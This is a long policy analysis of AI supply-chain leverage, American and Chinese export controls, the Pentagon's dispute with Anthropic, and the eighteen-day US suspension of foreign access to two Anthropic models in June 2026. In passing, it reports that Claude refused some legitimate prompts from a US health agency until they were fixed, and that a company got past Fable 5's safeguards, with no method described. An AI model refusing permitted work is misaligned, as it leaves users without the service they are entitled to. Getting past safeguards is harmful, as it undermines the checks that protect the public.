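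The study also finds that governments often overlook what they have. It covers 117 policy documents from the EU, the OECD and most of 47 countries and territories. About a third of the documents' references to elements concern only four elements, including public subsidies and national datasets, while a third of the 137 elements are never mentioned. The United States and China appear in most or all layers, and most European countries appear in fewer. But these counts are a poor measure of power, because several companies supplying the same element count as one position, and so does a monopoly. ASML's monopoly on EUV therefore adds no more to the Dutch total than a replaceable product would.

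### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

American jurisdiction over foreign chips and tools rests mainly on the foreign direct product rule. Hamamoto (2026) counts eleven versions of it in *Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) Explained*. For a chipmaking machine that ASML builds in the Netherlands and wants to sell in China, the rule works roughly as follows.

1. Washington claims jurisdiction over a foreign product made directly with certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment came from such technology. There is no minimum share of American parts, and the product may contain none.
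2. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended this to chipmaking tools that contain a chip made with American technology. Most chip factories use American equipment, so a single control chip can bring the whole machine under the rule.
3. The rule then looks at the destination and the buyer. It covers certain machines going to countries under an American arms embargo, China among them, and to particular factories on an American blacklist called the Entity List.
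4. If the product and the buyer both match, and the exporter knows this or has reason to, the exporter needs an American licence, even though the machine never enters the United States.
5. An exporter that ignores the rule risks fines and the loss of American technology. One company paid $300 million to settle a case over hard disk drives.

The rule does not currently cover what ASML and Tokyo Electron ship from their home countries. The versions for chipmaking equipment exempt 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, depending on where a machine ships from and where the seller is headquartered. A subsidiary in Southeast Asia may therefore need a licence that its parent in Tokyo does not. The versions for advanced chips and for Huawei have no such exemption.

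The United States grants the exemption and can withdraw it, but it has less reason to do so while Japan and the Netherlands impose similar controls themselves. Japan added advanced chipmaking equipment to its control list in July 2023. The Netherlands had already kept EUV machines from reaching China, and that September it began requiring licences for the better machines of the previous generation, deep ultraviolet (DUV). A month later, the United States claimed authority over two older DUV models if they contained any American parts. The Netherlands regained control over these exports largely by adopting the policy the United States wanted. In September 2024 it put the two models under its own licensing, so that ASML applied to the Dutch government instead.

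The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the Netherlands and Japan as unwilling participants that kept resisting parts of the American programme. They kept some room to disagree. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Tokyo Electron are still allowed to service machines in Chinese factories where American toolmakers are not.

A bill now before Congress would close that gap. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would give allied governments 150 days to match American controls on selling and servicing chipmaking tools. The administration could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. If an ally still had not complied, the administration would have to extend American jurisdiction to the tools, restrict the use of American components in them,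 or both. ChinaTalk expects the controls to be close to permanent, though the version introduced in April would expire after five years.

### ASML's leverage

A supplier gives its government usable leverage if four conditions hold. First, buyers can't replace the product within a few years. Second, they need a continuous supply, because otherwise they can wait out a dispute with what they already have. Third, the government has the legal power to stop supply, and no other government can take over that decision. Fourth, the government can withstand the likely retaliation.

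ASML meets the first condition better than any other company in the chain. It meets the second fairly well, because its machines need spare parts and constant maintenance. Some experts told ChinaTalk that the tools in China's most advanced factories would stop working within a year without foreign servicing. ChinaTalk doubts this, because most of the engineers who service them in China are Chinese and could change employers, and unauthorised vendors could supply some parts. Customers in Taiwan and the United States would have the same maintenance problem in a dispute with the Netherlands, and they would also get no new machines. But finished AI chips would keep running, so the damage would build up over months and years.

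Dutch leverage is weaker on the third condition. The Netherlands can refuse ASML an export licence, but the United States can also stop ASML's sales, both through the law and because ASML's EUV light sources come from Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego. The MATCH Act's provision on components would let Washington restrict the use of such parts without proving that an entire Dutch machine is an American product. In June the bill's sponsor, Representative Michael Baumgartner, drafted an amendment, posted by the House Rules Committee (2026), that named light sources, optics and lasers among possible chokepoints, meaning steps that few suppliers can perform and that buyers cannot soon replace. Some of those parts are European, though. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) notes that Zeiss and Trumpf, two of ASML's key suppliers, are German.

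The Netherlands also has reason to fear retaliation from China. In the autumn of 2025, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, European carmakers began running short of simple chips, and the government suspended its order within two months. ASML also relies on sales to China. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) puts the current share at about 20 percent. JPMorgan expects the MATCH Act to cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent if it passes. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion.

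The Dutch government has so far answered the bill with diplomacy. In November its foreign ministry said that measures reaching beyond American borders were unacceptable between partners. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, and the Dutch parliament sent Congress a letter of warning, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). None of these accounts mentions a threat to withhold machines from American customers. Governments rarely publicize such threats, but on the public record the Netherlands has used ASML to argue for an exception, not to extract concessions.

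### Taiwan, South Korea and Japan

TSMC is nearly as hard to replace as ASML, and its customers need new chips every quarter. Taiwan's government can also legally restrict exports. In September 2025 it announced limits on chip sales to South Africa in a dispute over its diplomatic office there, then suspended them within days. But Taiwan depends on American weapons and political support against China, so it could hardly use the same power against the United States. TSMC is also building factories in Arizona, which will slowly reduce what Taiwan could withhold.

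Washington has already shown that it can override TSMC's commercial interests. In 2020 it extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei, then one of TSMC's largest customers, and TSMC stopped supplying it. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* concludes that TSMC's need for equipment from America and its allies puts it within the American sphere of influence. That is well supported for sales to China, but such influence doesn't guarantee that Washington could keep the chips coming if war or a blockade closed Taiwan's factories. A closure would endanger everyone because the island is so important to the chip supply.

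South Korea's position in memory is at its strongest now because of the shortage. According to Epoch AI, large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and even for the ASML machines in them. SK Hynix can use this commercial power to raise prices, but whether Seoul can turn it into political power is less certain. American buyers have a domestic supplier in Micron, although it has no spare stock either, and Samsung and SK Hynix both need American permission for new equipment at their large factories in China.

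The American government also decides whether Korean companies may sell advanced memory to China. In December 2024, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers, worth about $1.4 billion. Companies had to comply with new American controls from the last day of that month, and the Chinese market then effectively closed. The timing suggests that buyers were stocking up before the deadline.

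South Korea may gain more from offering to supply memory chips than from threatening to withhold them. In October 2025, Nvidia agreed to provide more than 260,000 of its chips to the Korean government and Korean companies. Nobody has shown that Korea promised memory chips in return, but a country that supplies a scarce component is in a good position to ask for some of the finished products.

In 2019, Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea during a political dispute. South Korea responded by building up its own producers (Liu 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). Japan still leads in photoresists, and in 2024 a government-backed fund bought JSR, one of the main producers. This gives the Japanese government more control over JSR than the Dutch government has over ASML. But restricting exports gives customers a reason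 to find another supplier. ASML's finance chief makes a similar argument against the MATCH Act, saying it would push Chinese companies to build their own tools faster.

### A network of several players, or an American one?

Liu argues that these positions show the two-player picture misrepresents technological power. No country can make AI hardware alone, and states with different specialities could form small coalitions and bargain together. Liu's example is the optical components for AI chips, where companies in France, Israel, Sweden and the United States each do a different part of the work. Chatham House calls ASML a "geopolitical bargaining chip" for the Netherlands and advises middle powers to trade their specialities for guaranteed access to models or compute. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that only a coalition can match the scale of Chinese production, which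 gives Washington a reason to accept such deals.

Allies also matter because their companies could undercut American controls. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) estimates that American semiconductor firms would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year after a complete break with China. Firms in South Korea, the EU, Taiwan and Japan would gain a combined $62 billion. The study comes from ITIF, a Washington think tank that wants export controls kept to a minimum, and it models a far more drastic break than anyone has ordered. But the allies' large estimated gains explain why Washington needs them to follow its rules and threatens them when they hesitate.

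The other view, that Washington already controls these positions, fits most of what has happened since 2020. TSMC gave up Huawei as a customer, Samsung lost the Chinese market for advanced memory, and the Netherlands and Japan adopted controls Washington had asked for. No ally got the United States to abandon a major restriction in any of these cases, though the Dutch and Japanese have so far kept their servicing business and their exemptions.

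All these cases concern sales to China, however. An export control can stop a sale, but it can't make ASML ship a machine to Intel or SK Hynix send memory to Nvidia. If the Netherlands refused to supply American customers, Washington could punish it, but no American company could build the machines instead. The Dutch can therefore deter extreme treatment, such as a complete cut-off from American AI. The threat is much less useful in ordinary disputes, because carrying it out would badly harm ASML and Europe's security. ChinaTalk points out that allies did not break with Washington even over its threats to annex Greenland or the loss of access to Anthropic's Fable.

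The leading powers face retaliation too. China answered the December 2024 controls by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States (Holland & Knight, 2024). *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) puts China's share of the rare earths needed for chipmaking at about 90 percent. In May 2025 the United States stopped sales of chip design software to China, then lifted the ban little more than a month later during a trade truce. It has also suspended a rule extending its blacklists to companies at least half owned by listed firms, and the two governments say the suspension will last until 10 January 2027.

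Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in semiconductor supply. Its analysts used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to trace chips through the economy and model both a crisis in Taiwan and a separation of the US and Chinese economies. The estimate supports the idea of one leading power more than that of two equals, though the United States could still lose a great deal if Taiwan's factories stop.

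The United States has tried to turn this network into an alliance. On 12 December 2025, it signed the Pax Silica declaration on AI supply chains with Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2025). The Korea Times (2025) reported that the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended without signing. By June 2026 the group included the EU, India, Qatar and the Emirates, and 35 countries had signed a further declaration on AI, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Taiwan is missing from that list. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes it as a guest, even though most of the chips come from there.

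Pax Silica is unlikely to give suppliers a forum for joint bargaining, because the original signatures were non-binding and the State Department leads the group. Asia Society's *ASEAN hedges with Pax Silica* reports that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, has called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive" and wants countries to rely on partnerships with the United States. The Elcano institute adds that Europe weakens its bargaining position by having no common policy on semiconductors.

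The Netherlands joined the Pax Silica alliance in June, hoping to keep its leading role in chips (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI*, 2026). During the visit to Washington when the country joined, its trade minister objected to the American plans for ASML (Tom's Hardware, *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance in key win*). Membership has not stopped the MATCH Act, which its supporters now want to attach to the annual defence bill before Congress leaves for the holidays. The White House has told the Europeans that this is Congress's initiative.

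If the MATCH Act passes, the Dutch government can adopt the American controls within the deadline or refuse and see whether the United States enforces them. European governments defied American controls in 1982, when the Reagan administration forbade American companies and their European subsidiaries to work on a Soviet gas pipeline. They told companies to carry on, and the administration withdrew the order a few months later. But those governments considered the pipeline vital to their energy supply, whereas the MATCH Act mainly threatens the income of a few companies. ASML would also still need its light sources from San Diego if the dispute lasted.

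## Is it a contest between two states?

The two-player argument assumes that the United States and China each act as a single player and that both want the same thing from AI. The dispute over ASML fits poorly with the idea of a single American player, because the White House was telling Europeans that the plan came from Congress. Beijing and Washington also want different things from AI, and the American government only partly controls the companies that make the United States a player.

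### Do Beijing and Washington want the same thing?

Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a committee of the House of Representatives in April that Chinese policymakers want AI to be a general-purpose technology that improves factories, hospitals, laboratories, schools and government offices. This account by Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, contradicts the assumption of many people in Washington that the United States and China are racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. Transformer finds no mention of AGI in AI Plus, China's main plan for AI, and only a cautious promise to "explore development paths" towards it in the five-year plan of March 2026. The Chinese government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's scarce chips, as a serious state project to build AGI would require.

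Chinese developers put much of their effort into making models cheap to run. Many of their models use only part of the network for each piece of text, and some store numbers with less precision to save memory. They also publish their models' weights, which helped Alibaba's Qwen overtake Meta's Llama in popularity among developers. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen. Other Chinese companies are building AI into machines. Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and robotics is a key target of a new $138 billion national investment fund.

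It is hard to tell how much of this Beijing chose. Chan's testimony and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* both attribute it partly to government policy and partly to shortages. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. A country that can't get enough chips to lead at the frontier has good reason to say it is aiming for something else. If shortages explain everything, China will try to build the best model as soon as it has the chips.

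Beijing's treatment of Nvidia's chips is a partial test of whether it is racing to build the best model. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that when Washington allowed sales of the H200 to China, the Chinese government made its companies seek approval before buying any. A government that wanted the best model as soon as possible would have let them buy the chips freely. Beijing apparently cared more about building up Chinese chipmakers than about its labs' progress this year. It may still want to lead later, using Chinese chips.

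Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) takes the opposing view. It describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-funded, talented labs "chasing the frontier". As evidence, it cites Chinese executives who worry that a lack of compute will leave them further behind. Anthropic divides the competition into four parts: model capability, use at home, sales abroad, and political stability while the economy changes. It ranks capability first, partly because better models attract more users. The paper calls for the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening export controls and stopping distillation.

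Anthropic has an obvious interest in measures that would hold back its competitors, but its point about users is a good one. Kimi K3 attracted attention because it was nearly as good as the American models, so even a country that mainly wants wide adoption can't ignore the frontier.

Chan and Anthropic disagree less than they seem to, because Chan mostly describes the Chinese government and Anthropic mostly describes Chinese labs. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI. Anthropic acknowledges that Beijing treats putting AI to use as a high priority, and it dislikes the word "race" because the word suggests a finish line.

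Graylin, who spent decades building technology businesses in China for American companies, also thinks there is no finish line. He compares AI competition to a stag hunt, a standard game theory model in which two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. In his version, the United States is chasing superintelligence alone while China collects the hares, which are useful applications in industry. The comparison holds only if no country can reach superintelligence by itself, and many people at American labs believe that one can.

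American officials don't all have AGI in mind either. According to Transformer, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI a "distraction". David Sacks, when he ran AI policy there, defined winning as the world running on American technology instead of Chinese. By that definition the two governments do compete for the same thing, which is other countries' business. India, Brazil and Indonesia would then help decide who wins by choosing what to buy, which would give them more influence than they would have in a race between laboratories.

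### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations describes the AI world as bipolar but thinks the leading labs are becoming geopolitical powers themselves. The labs understand their technology better than regulators do. They could set technical standards before governments do, or cut off a weaker state's access to models in a dispute over taxes or content rules. Segal thinks companies and the American state have not settled who governs AI, and cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

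American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes a meeting on 24 February at which Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said he had many other suppliers, and that they would never hold "veto power" over his department.

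Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of sensitive military systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that the company is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential to it.

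Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, the official who had written the case against it emailed its chief executive about a possible contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

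Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, though she accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation.

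The courts also emphasised different facts about who controls a model. Lin relied on evidence that Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down Claude once the military has it. The appeals court stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude beforehand, and that these had stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Both can be true, because even if a lab cannot control a model remotely, its training still influenced what the model will refuse to do.

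In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A health ministry in another country could easily have the same trouble and would depend on Anthropic's goodwill to solve it.

The appeals ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court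 has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon moved classified AI work off Anthropic without waiting for the courts. By 10 September, 90 percent of that work had moved, according to Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. A day later, Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the rest would soon follow.

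Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic could control the other. The Pentagon replaced one of the world's best labs in about half a year, but it never got Claude on its own terms and did not carry out the threat to compel the company. Anthropic lost its military business, and it says the designation cost it billions of dollars (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). It still had $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter, and during the dispute government agencies kept talking to it about using its Mythos model.

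Supporters of the Pentagon want the state to have more power than this. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but a supplier of critical AI should not keep control over lawful military uses. The appeals ruling goes some way towards that position because it lets the Pentagon treat a refusal as a security risk, and the next lab that considers refusing will know this.

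The government had much less trouble in June, when it used its power over exports to cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models. For other countries, this power matters more than whether the Pentagon can win a contract dispute.

### How firmly does Beijing control its labs?

Graylin describes Chinese AI companies as putting far more effort into competing with each other than into working together. The Chinese government knew little about what DeepSeek had achieved until the company became famous in January 2025. Chinese companies also began publishing model weights for commercial reasons. Alibaba wanted cloud customers, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted outside developers to build on its models.

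But the Chinese state can step in when it thinks something important is at stake. It has pushed leading labs to adapt their models to Chinese chips before releasing them, and it reviews models before the public can use them. It also required approval for purchases of Nvidia chips, which limited what its labs could buy. Segal adds that China has spent a decade speeding the transfer of civilian technology to its army.

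A Chinese lab that refused the army's terms would be in a much weaker position than Anthropic. China's courts answer to the Communist Party, so the lab could hardly expect a judge to strike down any punishment. The word "player" therefore describes the Chinese state better than the American one. But Beijing mostly uses its power to set limits and priorities, and the labs decide which models to build.

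### Who benefits from the race story?

Transformer argues that technology companies sold Washington the idea of an AI race because it helped them get contracts, money and lighter regulation. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

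The same warning appeared in the 2024 campaign against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said the bill would let China take the lead. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its response and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

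Companies also use the story to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic says the United States must stay ahead by keeping advanced chips from China. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. So even if the story is true, it can't settle the argument over export controls.

The story may still be true even if the people telling it profit from it, and Transformer accepts that some of them sincerely believe it. Transformer also discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is one of the groups it says influenced Washington's thinking under President Biden. These interests are a reason to check both Transformer's article and OpenAI's claims, but not to dismiss either.

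The claim that the best models and most of the compute are American or Chinese rests on data from Epoch AI and Stanford, and it would hold even if no company had ever lobbied. There is much less evidence that Beijing is racing to AGI or that whoever gets there first will dominate permanently. The lobbying is therefore a better reason to doubt that the two countries are in a contest than to doubt that they are ahead of everyone else.

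Acting on this story may also have made it partly true. Chan told Congress that American controls on chips and chipmaking tools, imposed in Trump's first term and again in 2022 and 2023, together led Beijing to prioritise an independent chip industry. Whatever Chinese leaders intended before, they now have an urgent national programme to escape American control, which American officials can cite as proof of a race.

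### One supplier, two or several

"The AI Divide" says Malaysia plays the two suppliers, the United States and China, against each other. Other states will find this harder to do if the United States leads alone. China's models are some months behind, and its companies have far less compute to serve foreign customers. A government that wants the best model can buy it only from an American company, and threatening to buy from China instead gives it no leverage if the Chinese model can't do the job.

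A second-best supplier still limits what the best one can demand. Suppose a country would gain $10 billion a year from American models and $8 billion from Chinese ones, after paying for each. American companies and officials could then demand concessions worth up to $2 billion a year before the country did better by switching. Without the Chinese models or any other substitute, the limit would be $10 billion. The numbers are invented, but the limit is always the difference between the best option and the next best. Washington could raise it by threatening to penalize the switch, for example by sharing less intelligence with countries that use Chinese models.

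China wants the world to build on its technology, so it has reason to offer good models cheaply. This makes it a more useful second supplier than it would be if it cared only about having the best model, which it might keep for its own army and laboratories. But this may change, since Anthropic reports that Chinese labs seem to be moving towards keeping their best models closed.

Späth (2026), a researcher at the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, thinks in *The Great AI Game* that other states are in a separate contest. He accepts that the United States and China are in a winner-takes-all race, which Chan and Graylin would dispute, but says everyone else can get AI that is good enough without building a frontier model. Their task is "managed dependency", which means choosing their suppliers, using several where possible and negotiating the terms. Späth warns that this works only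 as long as open models keep catching up with closed ones within months.

If the companies decide, other states have more partners to bargain with. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all compete for customers, as do Alibaba and Moonshot in China. A government that dislikes one lab's price or restrictions can turn to another, which is how the Pentagon got out of its dispute. Few governments are as attractive to labs as the Pentagon, although several could come closer by buying together. A lab with tens of billions of dollars in revenue can afford to lose a small country's business, so it could carry out the kind of threat Segal describes.

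Competition between American labs also doesn't protect other states from an order from Washington that covers all the labs. A foreign ministry can choose among at least five American companies when negotiating prices and permitted uses, but it has to deal with one government over whether it may use American frontier models at all.

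## What does a state risk by depending on foreign models?

A state without a frontier lab can still use frontier models, as long as the company selling access and that company's government allow it. In June 2026 the US government withdrew its permission for two Anthropic models, then restored it 18 days later. How much such a decision would harm a country depends on how likely it is, how long it lasts, and how much worse the next-best model is for the task. For most work the loss would be modest, because capabilities that were new a year ago are now available cheaply, many of them in models anyone can download. The main exceptions are cyber defence and some military work, which are also the uses that most worry the US and Chinese governments.

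### Eighteen days in June

In early April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair their software before attackers had tools as good. Kerry (2026), a Brookings scholar and former acting commerce secretary, writes in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* that only American organisations took part at first, which frustrated foreign diplomats. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* reports that when Anthropic told Washington it intended to widen access, officials intervened, citing security and scarce compute.

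Anthropic widened access on 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government. The first American participants had been using the model for two months by then. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 150 more organisations in "more than 15 countries" were to join once they met its security requirements. Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil put the number of countries at fifteen. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* names fourteen, including France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea.

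On 9 June, Anthropic released two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. According to an official cited in Axios's *Scoop*, the administration had tried to persuade the company to hold the release back.

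The order came three days later, at 5:21 on the afternoon of Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order followed a report from another company that it had got past Fable 5's safeguards, though Anthropic found that several weaker models, one of them Chinese, could do the same work. The official who spoke to Axios said the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own national security systems.

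Foreign governments protested at once. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's digital chief, said that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk (Newman, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). The Commission warned that such measures must "not be discriminatory" (The Decoder, *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*). G7 leaders met at Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called there for "broad and inclusive" access, and that President Macron said France would not buy models that somebody could switch off overnight. Britain asked for an exemption, and Washington refused. Leaders at the summit also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models (Reuters, *At G7, Macron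 says he expects progress on broadening access*, 2026). The EU took its case to the White House because Anthropic could not lift the order (The Next Web, 2026).

On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. The same day, OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.6 models, but only to a small group of partners it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) attributes the limit to a government request, while the Carnegie paper says the administration barred a public release. A company can apply for a licence under an export order or challenge the order in court, but a request gives it nothing to challenge. OpenAI's limit also excluded most Americans, so it delayed general access rather than cutting off foreigners in particular. The administration later removed the limit.

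The government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards and promised the government earlier access to important new models. Anthropic and officials were still working out when foreign Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5.

The cut-off was narrower than many retellings suggest. Anthropic stated that all its other models remained available, which should include Mythos Preview, which its foreign partners had been promised ten days before. Ordinary customers abroad could go back to Claude Opus 4.8 or use OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They had used Fable 5 for three days at most, so few can have built anything important on it. The episode shows that Washington can cut off foreign users within hours, but it is a poor guide to the damage that cutting off every American model at once would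 cause.

### How likely is another cut-off?

One case is too few to estimate a rate, and the nearest precedents don't help much. Washington also reversed its 2025 licence requirement for sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China, as Brookings notes, but that measure was aimed at a rival. A more useful question is what would lead the American government to do this again and what would restrain it.

According to the official, the government wanted time to secure its own systems before foreigners had the model. It will have the same motive whenever a lab produces a model that is much better at hacking. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, thinks American restrictions would have come eventually and only their suddenness was unexpected.

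The main restraint on cutting off foreign access is the harm to the United States itself. In June, Americans lost the models along with everyone else, and more than 170 technology executives signed an open letter against the order. This restraint may weaken. The government approved American organisations for Mythos 5 within two weeks, and a lab that learns to verify nationality could exclude foreigners next time without cutting off its American customers.

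Kerry argues that the order also undermined the administration's own plan to get the world to adopt American AI. He was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance sent foreign customers looking for other suppliers. President Obama reassured Americans that the surveillance programme did not apply to them, which alarmed people abroad. The EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States. If Kerry is right, officials who remember that loss of trust should hesitate before issuing such an order, though in June they evidently thought the security risk justified it. Retaliation by suppliers such as the Netherlands might deter an extreme cut-off, but would be out of proportion to an 18-day interruption.

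Foreign customers now look more likely to face a quiet delay in getting new models than a sudden recall of existing ones. The June executive order on advanced AI set up a voluntary review before release, with up to 30 days of early access for the government. Anthropic has promised such access, and OpenAI limited a launch when officials asked. OpenAI objects that the practice keeps the best tools from "global partners who need them" and should not become the long-term default. But most foreign customers can tolerate a delay of a month or two. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, so these customers would usually do better to wait than to switch to an open-weight model.

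### China's draft controls

On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers running models on machines abroad if the models contain restricted technology, but not using them through apps, websites or programming interfaces. The strictest part would ban some exports outright, though few foreign buyers can have expected to get the technologies it covers. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the ban would apply to the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence, critical information infrastructure or core government work.

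| | American order, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Two, from one company | Any that contain restricted technology |
| Use over the internet | Licence needed for every foreigner | Exempt |
| Technology already public | Not relevant, since both models were closed | Exempt |
| Running a new model on machines abroad | Licence needed | Controlled, with simpler licensing for open-source exports and Chinese-run centres |
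| Status | Lifted after 18 days | Consultation closed on 15 November |

Washington stopped a service that ran on machines under American control, while Beijing proposes to leave such services alone and control the transfer of the technology itself. A hospital in Jakarta that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep running it whatever Beijing decides, and no American lab lets users download its best model. The hospital is less certain to get K3's successors. In July, Chinese officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Such restrictions could go well beyond the October draft.

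If Chinese labs stopped publishing weights, the models already downloaded would fall further behind the frontier. At the frontier's recent pace, a year without new Chinese weights would widen the gap between open and closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index from about 8 points to about 22, minus whatever Mistral and other open developers could make up.

Buying from both countries also gives less protection than it seems to. China's commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, for example by systems that can write and modify malware on their own. Washington had a similar fear in June. A state with an American and a Chinese supplier is fairly safe if it quarrels with one of the two countries, but it may be unable to get a model from either if both governments consider that model dangerous.

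### Four possible worlds

How much a country loses if it is cut off from foreign models depends on the frontier premium, which is the best systems' lead over open or cheaper ones. The Carnegie paper argues that a middle power should base its strategy on this premium and the speed of progress. Each can be high or low, which gives four scenarios.

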